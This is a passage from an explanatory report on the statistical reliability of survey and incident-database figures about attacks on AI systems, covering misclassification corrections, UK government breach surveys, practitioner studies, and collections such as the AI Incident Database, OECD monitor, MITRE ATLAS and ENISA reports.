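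Researchers can remove some bogus respondents. In Mercer's test, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, and the share fell to 1% when he excluded everyone who failed a trap question. But when he kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register, the share rose to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give their details.

HiddenLayer's respondents may not have come from an opt-in panel. Mercer studied the general public, and IT leaders could answer more carefully. But a survey open only to IT leaders gives anyone who wants the reward a reason to claim to be one. IBM's study is less exposed to this problem because Ponemon interviewed several people at each organisation.

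### False yeses and missed breaches

Honest respondents also make mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of organisations with a breach that say so, and *specificity* is the share of organisations without a breach that say so. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out how the two combine, in a review written for epidemiologists:

**reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

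Suppose a survey has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, and 5 of the 100 companies surveyed had a breach. Three of those 5 report it. Of the other 95, 19 wrongly report a breach, so the reported rate is 22%, and most of the reported breaches never happened. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the reported rate rises only to 24%.

Specificity matters so much here because most companies in the example had no breach, so many more companies could give a false yes than a false no. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the two errors cancel out when the true share is 33%. Above that, the survey understates the breach rate. If half of all companies had a breach, the survey would report 40%.

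A vague word such as "breach" lowers specificity, because respondents may answer yes after a blocked attack when the researcher meant only intrusions that exposed data. Poor monitoring lowers sensitivity, because a company can't report a breach it never noticed. Surveys of AI breaches probably have both problems, so we don't know whether the rates they report are too high or too low.

Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which works backwards from the reported share:

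**true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For HiddenLayer's 74%, the answer depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.5 | Specificity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 72% | 53% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 77% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

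The bottom row is impossible because, even if every company had a breach, only 60% would say so, which is less than the reported 74%. With a specificity of 0.8, the formula gives a true share of 135%. A reported 74% requires a sensitivity of at least 0.74, as long as companies with a breach are more likely to say yes than companies without one.

That is a lot to expect when, as HiddenLayer found, only 32% of companies used a technology solution to monitor or defend their AI. Some of the 98% who believed they had likely had a breach may also have said yes because of that belief rather than a specific incident. People who answer this way produce high sensitivity and low specificity, because they say yes whether or not there was a breach. The true share would then be towards the top right of the table, well below 74%.

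By the same reasoning, IBM's 13% is better supported but still imprecise. A reported rate of 13% requires a specificity of at least 0.87, since false yeses alone would otherwise exceed 13%. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true share among IBM's breached organisations is 4%. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.99, the true share is 20%.

Survey errors also distort comparisons between years. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a change looks smaller than it is. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, a reported rise of 7 percentage points would mean a true rise of 17.5 points. But if news coverage makes respondents quicker to call something an AI breach, and specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.72, the reported share also rises by about 7 points even though the true share stays at 10%.

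To choose the right cell in the table, a researcher needs validation data, which come from checking some of the answers against a more reliable source. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In an earlier study that compared the test with a laboratory method, it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

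For AI breaches, the equivalent would be for investigators to examine the systems of some respondents who reported a breach and some who reported none. IBM's report says researchers checked completed questionnaires for consistency and completeness, but it doesn't mention comparing them with forensic records. When there is no validation data, Edwards and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a range of plausible values, as in the table.

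### "Don't know" answers

In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations reported an AI breach and 8% didn't know whether they had had one. The breach rate is 13% if none of that 8% had a breach and 21% if all of them did. Leaving them out gives 14%, but this assumes that they had breaches at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful because an organisation that can't tell whether anyone has compromised its AI probably has worse monitoring than one that can.

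The upper bound for 2025 equals the share that IBM found in 2026, so the whole increase could come from organisations getting better at recognising breaches they would previously have been unsure about. That is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the two headline figures.

HiddenLayer's bounds for 2026 are much wider because 31% of its respondents didn't know whether they'd had a breach. The upper bound is therefore 31 points above the share who said yes. Bounds of this kind also assume every yes or no is correct, so false yeses and missed breaches add further error.

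### Events in the wrong year

Most of these surveys ask about the past 12 months, but people often recall an event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call *telescoping*. If breaches occur at a steady pace and respondents include everything from the past 15 months, they report 25% too many breaches. The reported share of companies with at least one breach rises a little less, for example from 10% to 12%.

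Slow detection lowers the reported rate. IBM's 2025 report gives the average time to identify a data breach as 181 days, or 185 days for breaches involving shadow AI. If every breach took exactly 181 days to identify, companies surveyed on December 31 about that year's breaches would know only about those that began in the first 184 days. The survey would miss about half of the year's breaches if they were spread evenly.

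Companies might also date a breach by when they found it. The survey then wouldn't miss half the breaches, but it would describe a 12-month period that began six months before the reported year. When attacks are increasing, the reported breach rate would be too low for that year.

### One breach or a thousand

Suppose a survey avoids all of these errors and measures prevalence exactly. Since prevalence counts each affected company only once, estimating the number of incidents requires an assumption about how they are distributed. The simplest assumption is that they strike at random and that every company faces the same average rate:

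**share with at least one incident = 1 − e^(−rate)**

Here e is about 2.718, and the rate is the average number of incidents per company per year. A share of 74% corresponds to a rate of 1.35. The table applies the formula to three survey results and, for comparison, to a share of 10%.

| Share with at least one incident | Incidents per company per year | Share if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
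| 10% | 0.11 | 19% |
| 32% (Gartner, attacks through the prompt) | 0.39 | 54% |
| 74% (HiddenLayer, 2025 edition) | 1.35 | 93% |
| 99% (Palo Alto Networks) | 4.6 | 99.99% |

Doubling the number of incidents almost doubles the share of companies that have had one when that share is low, but barely changes it when the share is close to 100%. Under this assumption, HiddenLayer's reported rise from 67% to 74% would mean 21% more incidents per company. IBM's 13% doesn't belong in the table because it covers only breached organisations.

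Attacks aren't spread evenly across companies. A bank with a public chatbot attracts more of them than a small manufacturer that uses AI to sort invoices, and some companies are hit repeatedly. If 74% of companies have an incident, the average must be at least 0.74 incidents per company, but the percentage sets no upper limit. The average of 1.35 assumes that chance alone determines which companies are hit.

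### More AI to attack

Prevalence can also rise because more companies use AI, even if each one is no more likely to be attacked. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with at least 10 employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. If attackers hit 10% of the businesses using AI each year, the share of all businesses of this size that were hit would rise from 1.2% to 3.5%. Someone could truthfully report that AI attacks had nearly tripled, even though the risk to a business using AI had stayed the same.

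Those businesses also used slightly more kinds of AI, 1.6 on average instead of 1.4. For every 100 businesses, the number of technologies in use rose from about 17 to 56. If each technology were attacked at a constant rate, the number of attacks would more than triple.

The ONS figures also give a rough idea of how much of IBM's rise from 13% to 21% could be due to growing AI use. They imply that AI use grew by about 48% a year on average. If it had grown at that pace among breached organisations, and the risk to each user had stayed the same, the 13% would have become about 19% a year later, which would account for most of the increase. But IBM's organisations come from many countries and are probably larger than the typical British business. Many may have adopted AI earlier, which would leave less room for growth. The explanation also works less well for HiddenLayer, whose respondents already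 worked with AI.

Exposure is also difficult to measure. ONS notes that a survey of senior executives put AI use at 71% of UK firms, twice its own figure. For the same number of attacks, the rate per AI-using business would be twice as high using the ONS figure. The number of businesses using AI is also a poor guide to how much each one has that could be attacked. Only 10% of the AI users in the ONS survey described their use as extensive, and larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure.

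### Why averages are more fragile than percentages

Florêncio and Herley examined surveys of financial losses from cybercrime and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed" in them. Their case rests partly on unequal response rates and partly on the problems that arise when researchers ask for an amount and average the answers.

They first point out that a few victims suffer most of the losses, so a sample that represents the population well can represent the losses badly. American wealth is similarly concentrated. The richest 1% of households own about a third of it, and a random sample of 1,000 households includes only about ten of them, so a third of the estimate depends on ten answers. Estimates of cybercrime losses depend on even fewer answers, because most respondents have no losses to report. If 2% of 1,000 people are victims and their losses are as concentrated as American wealth,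 one person accounts for about half of the estimate.

A few unchecked answers can distort a survey's estimate, because each answer is scaled up from the sample to the population. When 1,000 people stand for 200 million, one respondent who claims a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two respondents' answers, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it didn't match the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate and tripled it. In a 1983 survey of household finances, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion to the estimate of American wealth.

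Florêncio and Herley argue that survey errors can't roughly cancel when the answer is an amount, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while an exaggeration has no upper limit. They compare this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report between three and nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, although the averages must be the same in a population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a small number of men who report very many partners. If one man claims 100 partners when he had 50, 16 typical men would have to halve their own numbers to cancel his exaggeration.

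Florêncio and Herley test for concentration by comparing the mean with the *median*, the middle value when all the answers are sorted by size. In one set of complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575, so a few very large losses dominated. They recommend discarding any estimate published without the median or another measure of concentration.

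Most of this doesn't apply to the question of whether a company had an AI breach. Each respondent can only answer yes or no, so one false answer among 250 changes the result by at most 0.4 percentage points. False yeses and false noes may also offset each other. However, the argument about rare events still applies. If 1% of people had the experience and another 1% lie about it, up to half of the yeses are false, however many people take part.

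HiddenLayer's first survey reported a mean of 1,689 AI models per company but no median, so it fails Florêncio and Herley's test. Across 150 respondents, that mean implies about 253,000 models. If one respondent had claimed 250,000, the other 149 companies would have averaged about 22 each. Such an answer could be a typing error, or an honest reply from a company that trains a separate model for every customer. It is unknown whether any respondent gave such an answer.

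The earlier estimate of one breach a year for every 2,200 models relied on this mean. With 22 models per company instead, the estimate would be one breach a year for every 29 models.

IBM's average costs are less vulnerable to outliers because its study excludes very small and very large breaches. However, this also leaves the most expensive incidents out of the average.

### What surveys can still measure

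Adam Shostack, a colleague of Florêncio and Herley, largely agreed with them in his reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*. He had already co-written a book that called security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence. But he proposed a small exception for questions about what people know rather than what they think. Somebody in a company knows its security budget and how many people it employs, so a survey can collect those facts.

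Shostack then limited his exception, arguing that the average number of security staff at Boeing, an insurer and a food producer is not much use to anyone, and that demand for such figures mostly reflects how little data there is on which security measures work. He advised readers to ask the producers of any new survey how they had overcome the problems that Florêncio and Herley described. A commenter on the post, apparently Florêncio or Herley, agreed that surveys can be a great tool when done properly, and added that people should admit when they don't know something instead of circulating impressive numbers.

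Opinions can be worth collecting too. Shostack gave the example of consumer confidence, which has been a good predictor of spending.

Many companies have no reliable way to find out whether their AI systems have been breached, but they can much more easily check whether they have bought a tool to monitor those systems. HiddenLayer's finding that 32% had such a tool is therefore probably more dependable than its finding that 74% definitely had a breach, even though both come from the same 250 people. The 74% may still be useful as a measure of opinion. In the same survey, 96% of companies were increasing their AI security budgets, and IT leaders' level of worry probably predicts that spending better than it predicts attacks.

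## Official and academic surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also surveys companies about security incidents every year, and it publishes most of the details that commercial sponsors leave out. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and 38% had experienced phishing, in which attackers use fraudulent emails or websites to try to trick staff. Both figures cover cyber attacks in general, so they aren't directly comparable with HiddenLayer's 74% or IBM's 13%. But DSIT documents them in enough detail to show how much a breach rate depends on survey choices that commercial reports rarely disclose.

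### How the survey works

The research company Ipsos runs the survey for DSIT and the Home Office. According to DSIT's technical report, Ipsos selected 60,011 businesses from a commercial database and used 29,240 of them. Interviewers called each one at least seven times unless they first got an interview, a refusal or enough information to judge whether the business was eligible. They asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. Between August and December 2025, 2,112 businesses took part, 96% of them by telephone. Sole traders, public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence were not eligible.

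Ipsos oversampled large businesses because a simple random sample would have contained hardly any, then weighted the answers to correct for this. Businesses with at least 250 employees made up 7% of the interviews but 1% of the weighted result, while those with fewer than 10 employees made up 55% of the interviews and 81% of the weighted result. Without this correction for size, the headline figure would have been about 48% instead of 43%.

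Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 2,112 interviews carry as much information as a simple random sample of 1,376, so the margin of error is up to 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 43% figure is about 40% to 46%. In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation found the statistics clear and insightful. One of its few complaints was that readers have to look up the margin of error, and it asked DSIT to state it plainly.

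DSIT also discloses errors in the survey. Because of a programming error, 493 respondents were not asked one of the questions about fraud. Ipsos called them back and recovered 72% of the answers, and DSIT marked the other 140 cases as missing. Researchers also listened to recordings to check five suspicious numerical answers, and changed the responses of two organisations.

The weakest part of the survey is its response rate, which was 7% for businesses, or 13% after allowing for unusable numbers and ineligible companies. The adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 edition. DSIT points out that a low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the results, but the bias could be large. If victims were twice as likely as other businesses to take part, a reported 43% would mean a true share of 27%, and if they were half as likely, it would mean 60%. Weighting by size, sector and region can't correct for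 this, because victims and non-victims that match on all three may still differ in their willingness to respond. DSIT suspects that businesses with serious incidents are less inclined to take part, though it has no direct evidence.

DSIT also warns that the survey covers only attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report, so it may underestimate the real number. Only 32% of businesses had used security monitoring tools in the past year.

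### Four rates from the same interviews

DSIT's published questionnaire shows what the 43% includes. Interviewers read out ten types of incident, plus "any other types", and asked whether each had happened in the last 12 months, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". A phishing email counts even if nobody clicked on it, as does an employee accidentally opening a restricted file.

DSIT also reports a narrower category, cyber crime, which excludes accidents and attacks that software stopped. Phishing counts as a crime only if an employee engaged with it or the attacker had tailored it to the organisation. Together with the finding that 51% of affected businesses had experienced only phishing, this gives four different rates:

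| What counts as an incident | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% |
| Any breach or attack other than phishing (calculated) | 21% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% |

The highest of the four rates is about 14 times the lowest, although all four come from the same survey. HiddenLayer's 74% is less than six times IBM's 13%. Different definitions could therefore produce a gap that large even if the two companies had surveyed identical samples.

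The survey also shows that prevalence is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Victims of cyber crime experienced a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19, because some were hit many times. DSIT uses the mean to estimate that businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes, or about 3.7 per business. That is about 17 times the 0.21 per business that a prevalence of 19% would imply if crimes struck at random and every business faced the same risk.

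Almost all of those crimes were phishing. The assumption that crimes strike at random fits the roughly 70,000 others much better. It implies 0.03 crimes per business, and DSIT's estimate is 0.05. The assumption probably fits phishing worse because phishing is easy to repeat, while breaking into a network takes more effort. Prompt injection is also easy to repeat, since an attacker can send the same text to a chatbot thousands of times.

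DSIT stopped reporting average costs this year because a few organisations can account for most of the total, the problem Florêncio and Herley described. The median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. IBM's average of $4.99 million is for a much rarer kind of event.

### What the survey asks about AI

The 2025/2026 edition added two questions about AI. In response to the first, 31% of businesses said they were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only those businesses were asked the second question, and 24% of them, or about 7% of all businesses, said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. The 31% is a poor measure of exposure to attack because it includes businesses that are only considering AI and have no AI systems to attack yet.

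The two questions and the list of incidents don't mention attacks on AI systems. A respondent whose chatbot had leaked customer records might have chosen "unauthorised accessing of files or networks" or "any other types", but the published results wouldn't show that AI was involved. The 43% is therefore not evidence that attacks on AI systems are common or that they are rare.

Adding a question about attacks on AI systems could fill this gap. If 2% of businesses had experienced such an attack, a sample of this size would measure the share to within about 0.7 percentage points. False reports of attacks would be a harder problem, and they distort the estimate most when the true share is this small.

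The wording of any new question would also need testing. In the pilot for this edition, respondents struggled to understand "pseudonymisation" and some interviewers struggled to pronounce it, so Ipsos removed the word. The owner of a small shop might also struggle to understand "prompt injection". Ipsos also tested a question on AI defence, but it was dropped because the answers were of limited use and the questionnaire was already long. Any new question would now be a matter for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which took over responsibility for cyber security policy in July 2026, according to its *Cyber security breaches survey* page.

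### The charge that the survey misses AI threats

*UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) collected reactions from executives at three security companies on the day DSIT published the survey results. Merlin Gillespie of Cybanetix was the most critical, calling the survey "fundamentally flawed". He argued that AI is making attacks cheaper, faster and more sophisticated, and that the survey barely mentions it.

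His complaint is about AI-enabled attacks, which the survey counts but doesn't label. For example, it counts a phishing email written by AI as phishing. The share of businesses that experienced phishing fell from 42% in 2023/2024 to 38% in 2025/2026, when it should have risen if AI had allowed attackers to reach many more businesses. The share that experienced ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal files and demand payment, also fell, from 3% to 1%.

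AI may still have made a difference, because the number of phishing emails could have grown while the share of businesses receiving any fell. In follow-up interviews, some respondents said phishing had become easier for attackers and that they thought it was more common. Attacks may also have become more harmful, as the share of businesses reporting that a breach or attack cost them revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%. Dan Lattimer of Semperis, another of the executives, linked that rise to a lack of recovery plans rather than to AI.

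Asking respondents whether the attacker used AI would not help much, because the recipient of a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Respondents are better placed to know whether their own chatbot has been misused. The lack of a question about attacks on AI systems is therefore the more serious omission, but none of the three executives complained about it.

### The 2024 survey of businesses that use AI

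DSIT had already asked about breaches involving AI two years earlier, in its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). Between 10 January and 13 February 2024, IFF Research conducted telephone interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. It aimed for 50 interviews in each of seven groups of industries, chosen because AI use was likely to be high or because an attack could do great harm to society.

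IFF called 10,924 businesses, and 3% took part, or 16% of the 2,193 with a definite outcome. These figures understate businesses' willingness to take part, since 1,059 of those called had no AI and no plans for any. A bigger problem is that IFF didn't weight the answers. Medium-sized and large businesses made up 30% of the sample but about 4% of all businesses with employees. Correcting for this would have required weights so large that they left too little information, so DSIT says the results do not represent businesses in general.

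Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40% had specific cyber security practices for it. The newer survey found 24%, but that figure includes businesses that were only considering AI and gives very small businesses their full weight, so the difference does not show that protection has declined.

According to its technical report, DSIT's 2024 survey asked whether the organisation had "identified a vulnerability or been breached" because of the AI service in its infrastructure. Interviewers put this question only to businesses that had outsourced some AI development, not to those that had just built their own models or bought a finished product such as ChatGPT. The question had no time limit, so a breach from several years earlier would count.

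Of the businesses asked, 4% had experienced a breach, 11% had found a vulnerability without being breached, and 81% had experienced neither. DSIT says 35 businesses outsourced development, but the 4% figure doesn't fit that number, because one business out of 35 would round to 3% and two would round to 6%. All three percentages fit a group of 27, with one breach, three vulnerabilities and 22 businesses that had neither, so perhaps some of the 35 didn't answer.

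In that case, the UK government's figure for AI breaches is based on one business. If the 27 businesses were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.1% to 19%. The result is too imprecise to show whether AI breaches were rare or fairly common, but it is hard to reconcile with a rate of three quarters.

### What telephone interviews fix

Telephone interviewing largely avoids the bogus respondents found in opt-in panels. Ipsos starts with a listed business, calls its head office and asks for the right person, who has little to gain from lying. For the breaches survey, Ipsos offered large businesses a £10 donation to charity. A supervisor also listened in on at least 10% of the interviews.

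The UK government's survey used to be more like those of commercial sponsors. From 2012 to 2015, it relied on businesses that chose to take part online, with more weight on large ones. DSIT says the results can't be compared with those of the current series.

A genuine respondent can still be poorly informed. In the 2025/2026 survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, although Ipsos interviewed the person most responsible for cyber security. In the 2024 survey, 29% of those who had or planned specific security practices for AI couldn't say what those practices were. Shostack argued that surveys can at least collect facts that somebody in the company knows, but the interviewer may not be speaking to that person. Respondents who don't know what protects their AI may also be unaware of a breach.

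Respondents may also be reluctant to admit a breach to a stranger on the phone. Interviewers promise confidentiality, but DSIT still lists respondents' wish to give a favourable impression among the survey's limitations. Publishing the questionnaire doesn't remove any of these errors, but it lets readers work out whether some of them raise or lower the result, as with the phishing emails that nobody opened.

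### Surveys of practitioners

Academic and industry researchers have also surveyed people who work with machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI. These studies mostly predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they are better evidence of past attack rates than of current ones.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample is too small to establish how common attacks were, but the finding suggests that many organisations would have had difficulty detecting one.

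*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) asked 139 practitioners directly about attacks. Some reported attacks on their machine learning systems, but these were less common than ordinary security incidents. This comparison is more informative than a percentage alone because the same people answered both questions, so whatever influenced who took part affected both answers. It doesn't correct for differences in detection, though, since companies have had decades to learn to spot malware and much less time to learn to spot a poisoned dataset.

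In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks. All six could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would usually get. This suggests one reason why attacks that work in a laboratory may be uncommon elsewhere. An attack that requires a copy of the training data, for instance, does not threaten a company that keeps its data private, unless the attacker first breaks in by other means.

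### Why the official rate is lower

DSIT's 2024 survey is the closest official comparison with the commercial figures. Its figure was 4%, whereas 77% of companies in HiddenLayer's first survey had identified breaches to their AI. Timing can't explain the gap, because IFF finished DSIT's interviews three weeks before HiddenLayer released its survey. The lack of a time limit in DSIT's survey can't explain it either, because that should have made its figure higher. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because 77% is far above the upper end of DSIT's confidence interval.

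Definitions could account for more of the gap. If HiddenLayer's respondents counted every weakness they found as a breach, the equivalent figure in DSIT's survey would be 15%, still only a fifth of HiddenLayer's. But DSIT didn't ask about failed attacks, which the breaches survey shows can add a lot. If HiddenLayer's respondents counted those too, wording could explain some or even all of the remaining difference.

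Company size probably matters less. In the 2025/2026 survey, 69% of large businesses had experienced some breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than 10 employees. The gap was wider for cyber crime, at 48% compared with 17%. If AI breaches followed the cyber crime pattern, the rate among large businesses might be nearly three times the rate among very small ones. Applying that ratio to DSIT's 4% gives about 11%, which overstates the effect because the 2024 sample already included many larger businesses.

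The two surveys also reached people with very different amounts of AI to attack. HiddenLayer's respondents reported an average of 1,689 models per company, while 64% of the AI users in DSIT's survey used only one type of AI technology. DSIT also didn't ask its question of businesses that only built their own AI, although they may be the most likely to download an infected model. Neither survey gives a breach rate per AI system, so the data can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from greater exposure, looser definitions or biased recruitment. Asking HiddenLayer's question in a telephone survey like DSIT's would at least separate the effect of the wording from that of the recruitment.

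Poor detection could also have lowered DSIT's figure, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap by itself. If 77% of the businesses DSIT surveyed had had a breach and only 4% reported one, about 19 out of every 20 victims would have missed it or kept it quiet. A more moderate failure is plausible. If one victim in three knew about the breach and admitted it, and nobody reported one by mistake, the true share would be about 11%.

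The breaches survey can't show how much detection affects the number of attacks businesses report, because larger businesses also tend to do more to detect them. Among large businesses, 91% had taken steps to identify cyber risks in the past year, compared with 52% of all businesses. Large businesses may report more attacks because they experience more, because they notice more, or both. DSIT deposits the anonymised answers in the UK Data Archive, so researchers could compare businesses of the same size with and without monitoring tools. Cause and effect would still be hard to separate, because 61% of businesses took action after a breach or attack to prevent another, and some of them may have bought their monitoring tools for that reason.

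## Incident databases and case reports

Editors compile incident collections from events that somebody has already described, so a respondent's poor memory can't distort them as it can a survey of companies. The contents depend on who wrote about the events and which ones the editors accept.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. According to the database's history page, its organisers built the early collection partly by searching Google and reading the relevant links on the first three pages of results. They left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless.

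The current rules are more detailed. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An AI system counts as a cause if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record an event in which a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, but they usually don't record one in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The same rule probably excludes most failed attacks on AI systems, because a chatbot that refuses a malicious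 instruction has prevented the harm itself. Editors also normally exclude researchers' demonstrations of an attack, unless someone was harmed or nearly harmed.

The database's editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them in September 2024, or about four reports per incident.

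Many of these incidents, such as accidents with self-driving cars and discrimination by algorithms, had no attacker. Atherton and McGregor distinguish security incidents, in which an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system, from misuse and failure. One of their examples is a support chatbot that someone manipulates into handing over control of an account. But they treat the three categories as overlapping aids to analysis, not as types of record, so the total doesn't show how many incidents were attacks on AI systems. A researcher would have to go through the incidents one by one to count them.

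### The OECD's monitor

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for most of the selection. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the collection to determine whether to merge them.

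An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. Both terms apply whether or not there was an attacker. If an attacker extracted customers' data from a chatbot, the event could be an incident, while a researcher's demonstration that this was possible might be a hazard.

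The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output on the same page, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Over a year, those rates would produce about 3,700 and 11,000 events. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles, and it expects the collection to contain errors and omissions. In November 2024, it switched from older machine learning techniques to language models. It is reclassifying earlier events with the new method, but until it finishes, comparisons across that date will mix the two methods.

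### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies break down individual attacks into these techniques. ATLAS is the only one of the four collections discussed here devoted to attacks on AI systems, but it is also by far the smallest. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 57 case studies, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42. The counts may differ because the two pages date from different times.

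EC-Council misleadingly calls all 57 cases in ATLAS "real-world". Some are exercises in which researchers or a company's own testers attacked a system to show that it could be done, so the number of attacks by real adversaries is lower. Even with the exercises included, the total is less than a third of the number of companies (185) that reported a breach in a single edition of HiddenLayer's survey.

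ATLAS depends on voluntary contributions. MITRE has introduced submission procedures that make it easier for outsiders to propose case studies, and MITRE (2026) also lists faster reporting of new threats among the project's improvements. Both changes should increase the number of case studies even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

### The claim of "thousands" of attacks

In late 2022, Abigail Maines, HiddenLayer's chief revenue officer, wrote in SC Media's *Three best practices for AI/ML security* that the "Adversarial AI Incident Database" provides "thousands of examples of AI attacks". No collection examined here has exactly that name, but the AI Incident Database has the closest one.

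If she meant that one, the claim is wrong. Almost two years later, it still had only about 750 incidents, including car accidents and biased algorithms. It did have thousands of reports, so she may have counted articles instead of events and then described them all as attacks. If she meant ATLAS, whose full name begins with "Adversarial", the claim is further off, since even the higher figure for its case studies is 57.

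### How ENISA produces its yearly report

ENISA explains its method well enough to follow from start to finish. For the 2025 edition, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, it collected 4,875 incidents, mostly from open sources such as news and security companies' publications.

If an organisation worked in several sectors, ENISA's analysts chose one or recorded the sector as unknown, to avoid inflating the threat. 28.5% of incidents had no sector, often because the original report gave only a vague description such as "private companies". To identify the groups behind attacks, ENISA relied on national authorities and on security companies it trusted.

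ENISA's open sources determine much of what its analysts find. About 77% of the incidents were DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic to knock it offline, and the groups responsible often announce them. Espionage typically comes to light between six months and more than four years later. ENISA stopped collecting incidents on the last day of the reporting period, so it will have missed many of the less visible intrusions. Someone who secretly copies a company's AI model has as much reason as a spy to hide it.

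ENISA also adds outside material to its own data. In the body of the 2025 report, it cites a report by KnowBe4, a security company, for the claim that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI to some extent. In the executive summary, it instead gives the figure as the share of "observed social engineering activity worldwide", a much broader category that includes fraudulent phone calls. Readers could easily assume that ENISA calculated the figure from its own 4,875 incidents.

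Some of the agency's footnotes were also unreliable. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences examined two ENISA reports from late 2025 and found strong indications that AI had invented sources. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that, by one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, and that ENISA later corrected some of the links. Readers can't use a broken footnote to check an incident, though the incident may still have happened. In the next edition, ENISA (2026) disclosed limited use of AI to collect and process data, and stated that experts had reviewed all the results.

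### From 4,875 incidents to 8,257

The 2026 edition covers 8,257 incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). That is 69% more than the previous edition. But the new edition covers the calendar year 2025, so both editions include the first six months of that year. The 69% is therefore not a year-on-year increase, and adding the two totals would count some incidents twice.

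The types of incident also changed too much for a change in attacker activity to be a likely explanation. A broader category or a more thorough search is more likely. Intrusions made up 17.8% of the earlier total, or about 870, while "unauthorised access" made up 39.5% of the later one, or about 3,260. If both editions recorded the shared months in the same way, then even if all 870 intrusions took place in those months, about 2,390 incidents would have to fall in the second half of 2025, a monthly rate about five and a half times the earlier average.

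The blog post *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026) puts the 2024 edition's total at 11,079 and attributes the subsequent drop to 4,875 to changes in methodology. A plot of the three totals would appear to show cyber attacks in Europe falling by 56% and then rising by 69%.

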